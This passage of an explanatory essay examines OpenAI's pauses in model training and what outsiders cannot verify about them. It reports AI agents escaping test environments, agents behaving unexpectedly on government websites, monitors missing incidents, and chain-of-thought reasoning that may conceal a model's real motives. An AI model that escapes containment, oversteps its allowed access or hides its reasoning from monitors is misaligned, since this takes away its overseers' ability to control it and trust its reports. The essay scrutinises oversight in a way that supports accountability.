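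This criticism matters more for some dangers than for others. A pause reduces the risk that OpenAI's research environment fails to contain its model, whatever Anthropic does. But if the doubt is whether the world can cope with models at the Critical level, a pause by one company only delays their arrival, perhaps not by much. The pauses of August and September were mainly about containment, so they made sense even without competitors' cooperation.

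Others object that releases went on. OpenAI's *Safety* page lists GPT-6.1 Terra on 26 October, less than four weeks after training resumed, and GPT-6 Cyber on 5 November. Axios observed in August that OpenAI and Anthropic were slowing some work but neither was stopping. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, replied that pacing does not mean a fixed delay. She thinks developers should take enough time to meet reasonable safety standards. By that measure, a release after a pause is not evidence that the pause failed, as long as the developer met the standard and nobody lowered it to suit the schedule.

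### What outsiders cannot check

Andrew Freedman, head of the AI safety organisation Fathom, considered OpenAI's August effort legitimate but told Axios that its length and robustness would depend on market pressure and on how hard it is to verify alignment inside a company. Verification is even harder from outside, because a reader of OpenAI's announcements cannot confirm which runs stopped, how many alerts staff dismissed as false within 30 minutes, or how many incidents the monitors missed.

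Even the timing of the September pause was unclear at first. Condon reported that OpenAI decided to pause on 25 or 26 September, hours after the company disclosed unexpected behaviour by its agents on government websites. OpenAI later said that the pause had begun on 20 September and gave a different incident as the reason. The public had therefore learned of the pause several days late and linked it to the behaviour on government websites.

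Monitoring has its own uncertainty. Some of it relies on reading a model's chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before it acts. Forlini notes research by Anthropic and others showing that this text does not always reflect a model's real motives. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, answered that the company had designed its training to minimise the chance that models would learn to hide their intentions there. Outsiders would need access to the training process and the monitoring records to test this claim.

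Publishing more documents would help only partly. The reviewers of Google DeepMind's safety case, for example, could not tell whether the company had used it to make a decision. GovAI, a research organisation, has proposed embedded assessments, which it expects to allow deeper examination of risks that depend on a company's internal systems and practices. Courts may also obtain evidence that companies do not volunteer. According to EconoTimes, California sued OpenAI on 18 November over at least 80 incidents in which the company's agents had escaped test environments, and asked for a court order requiring safeguards.
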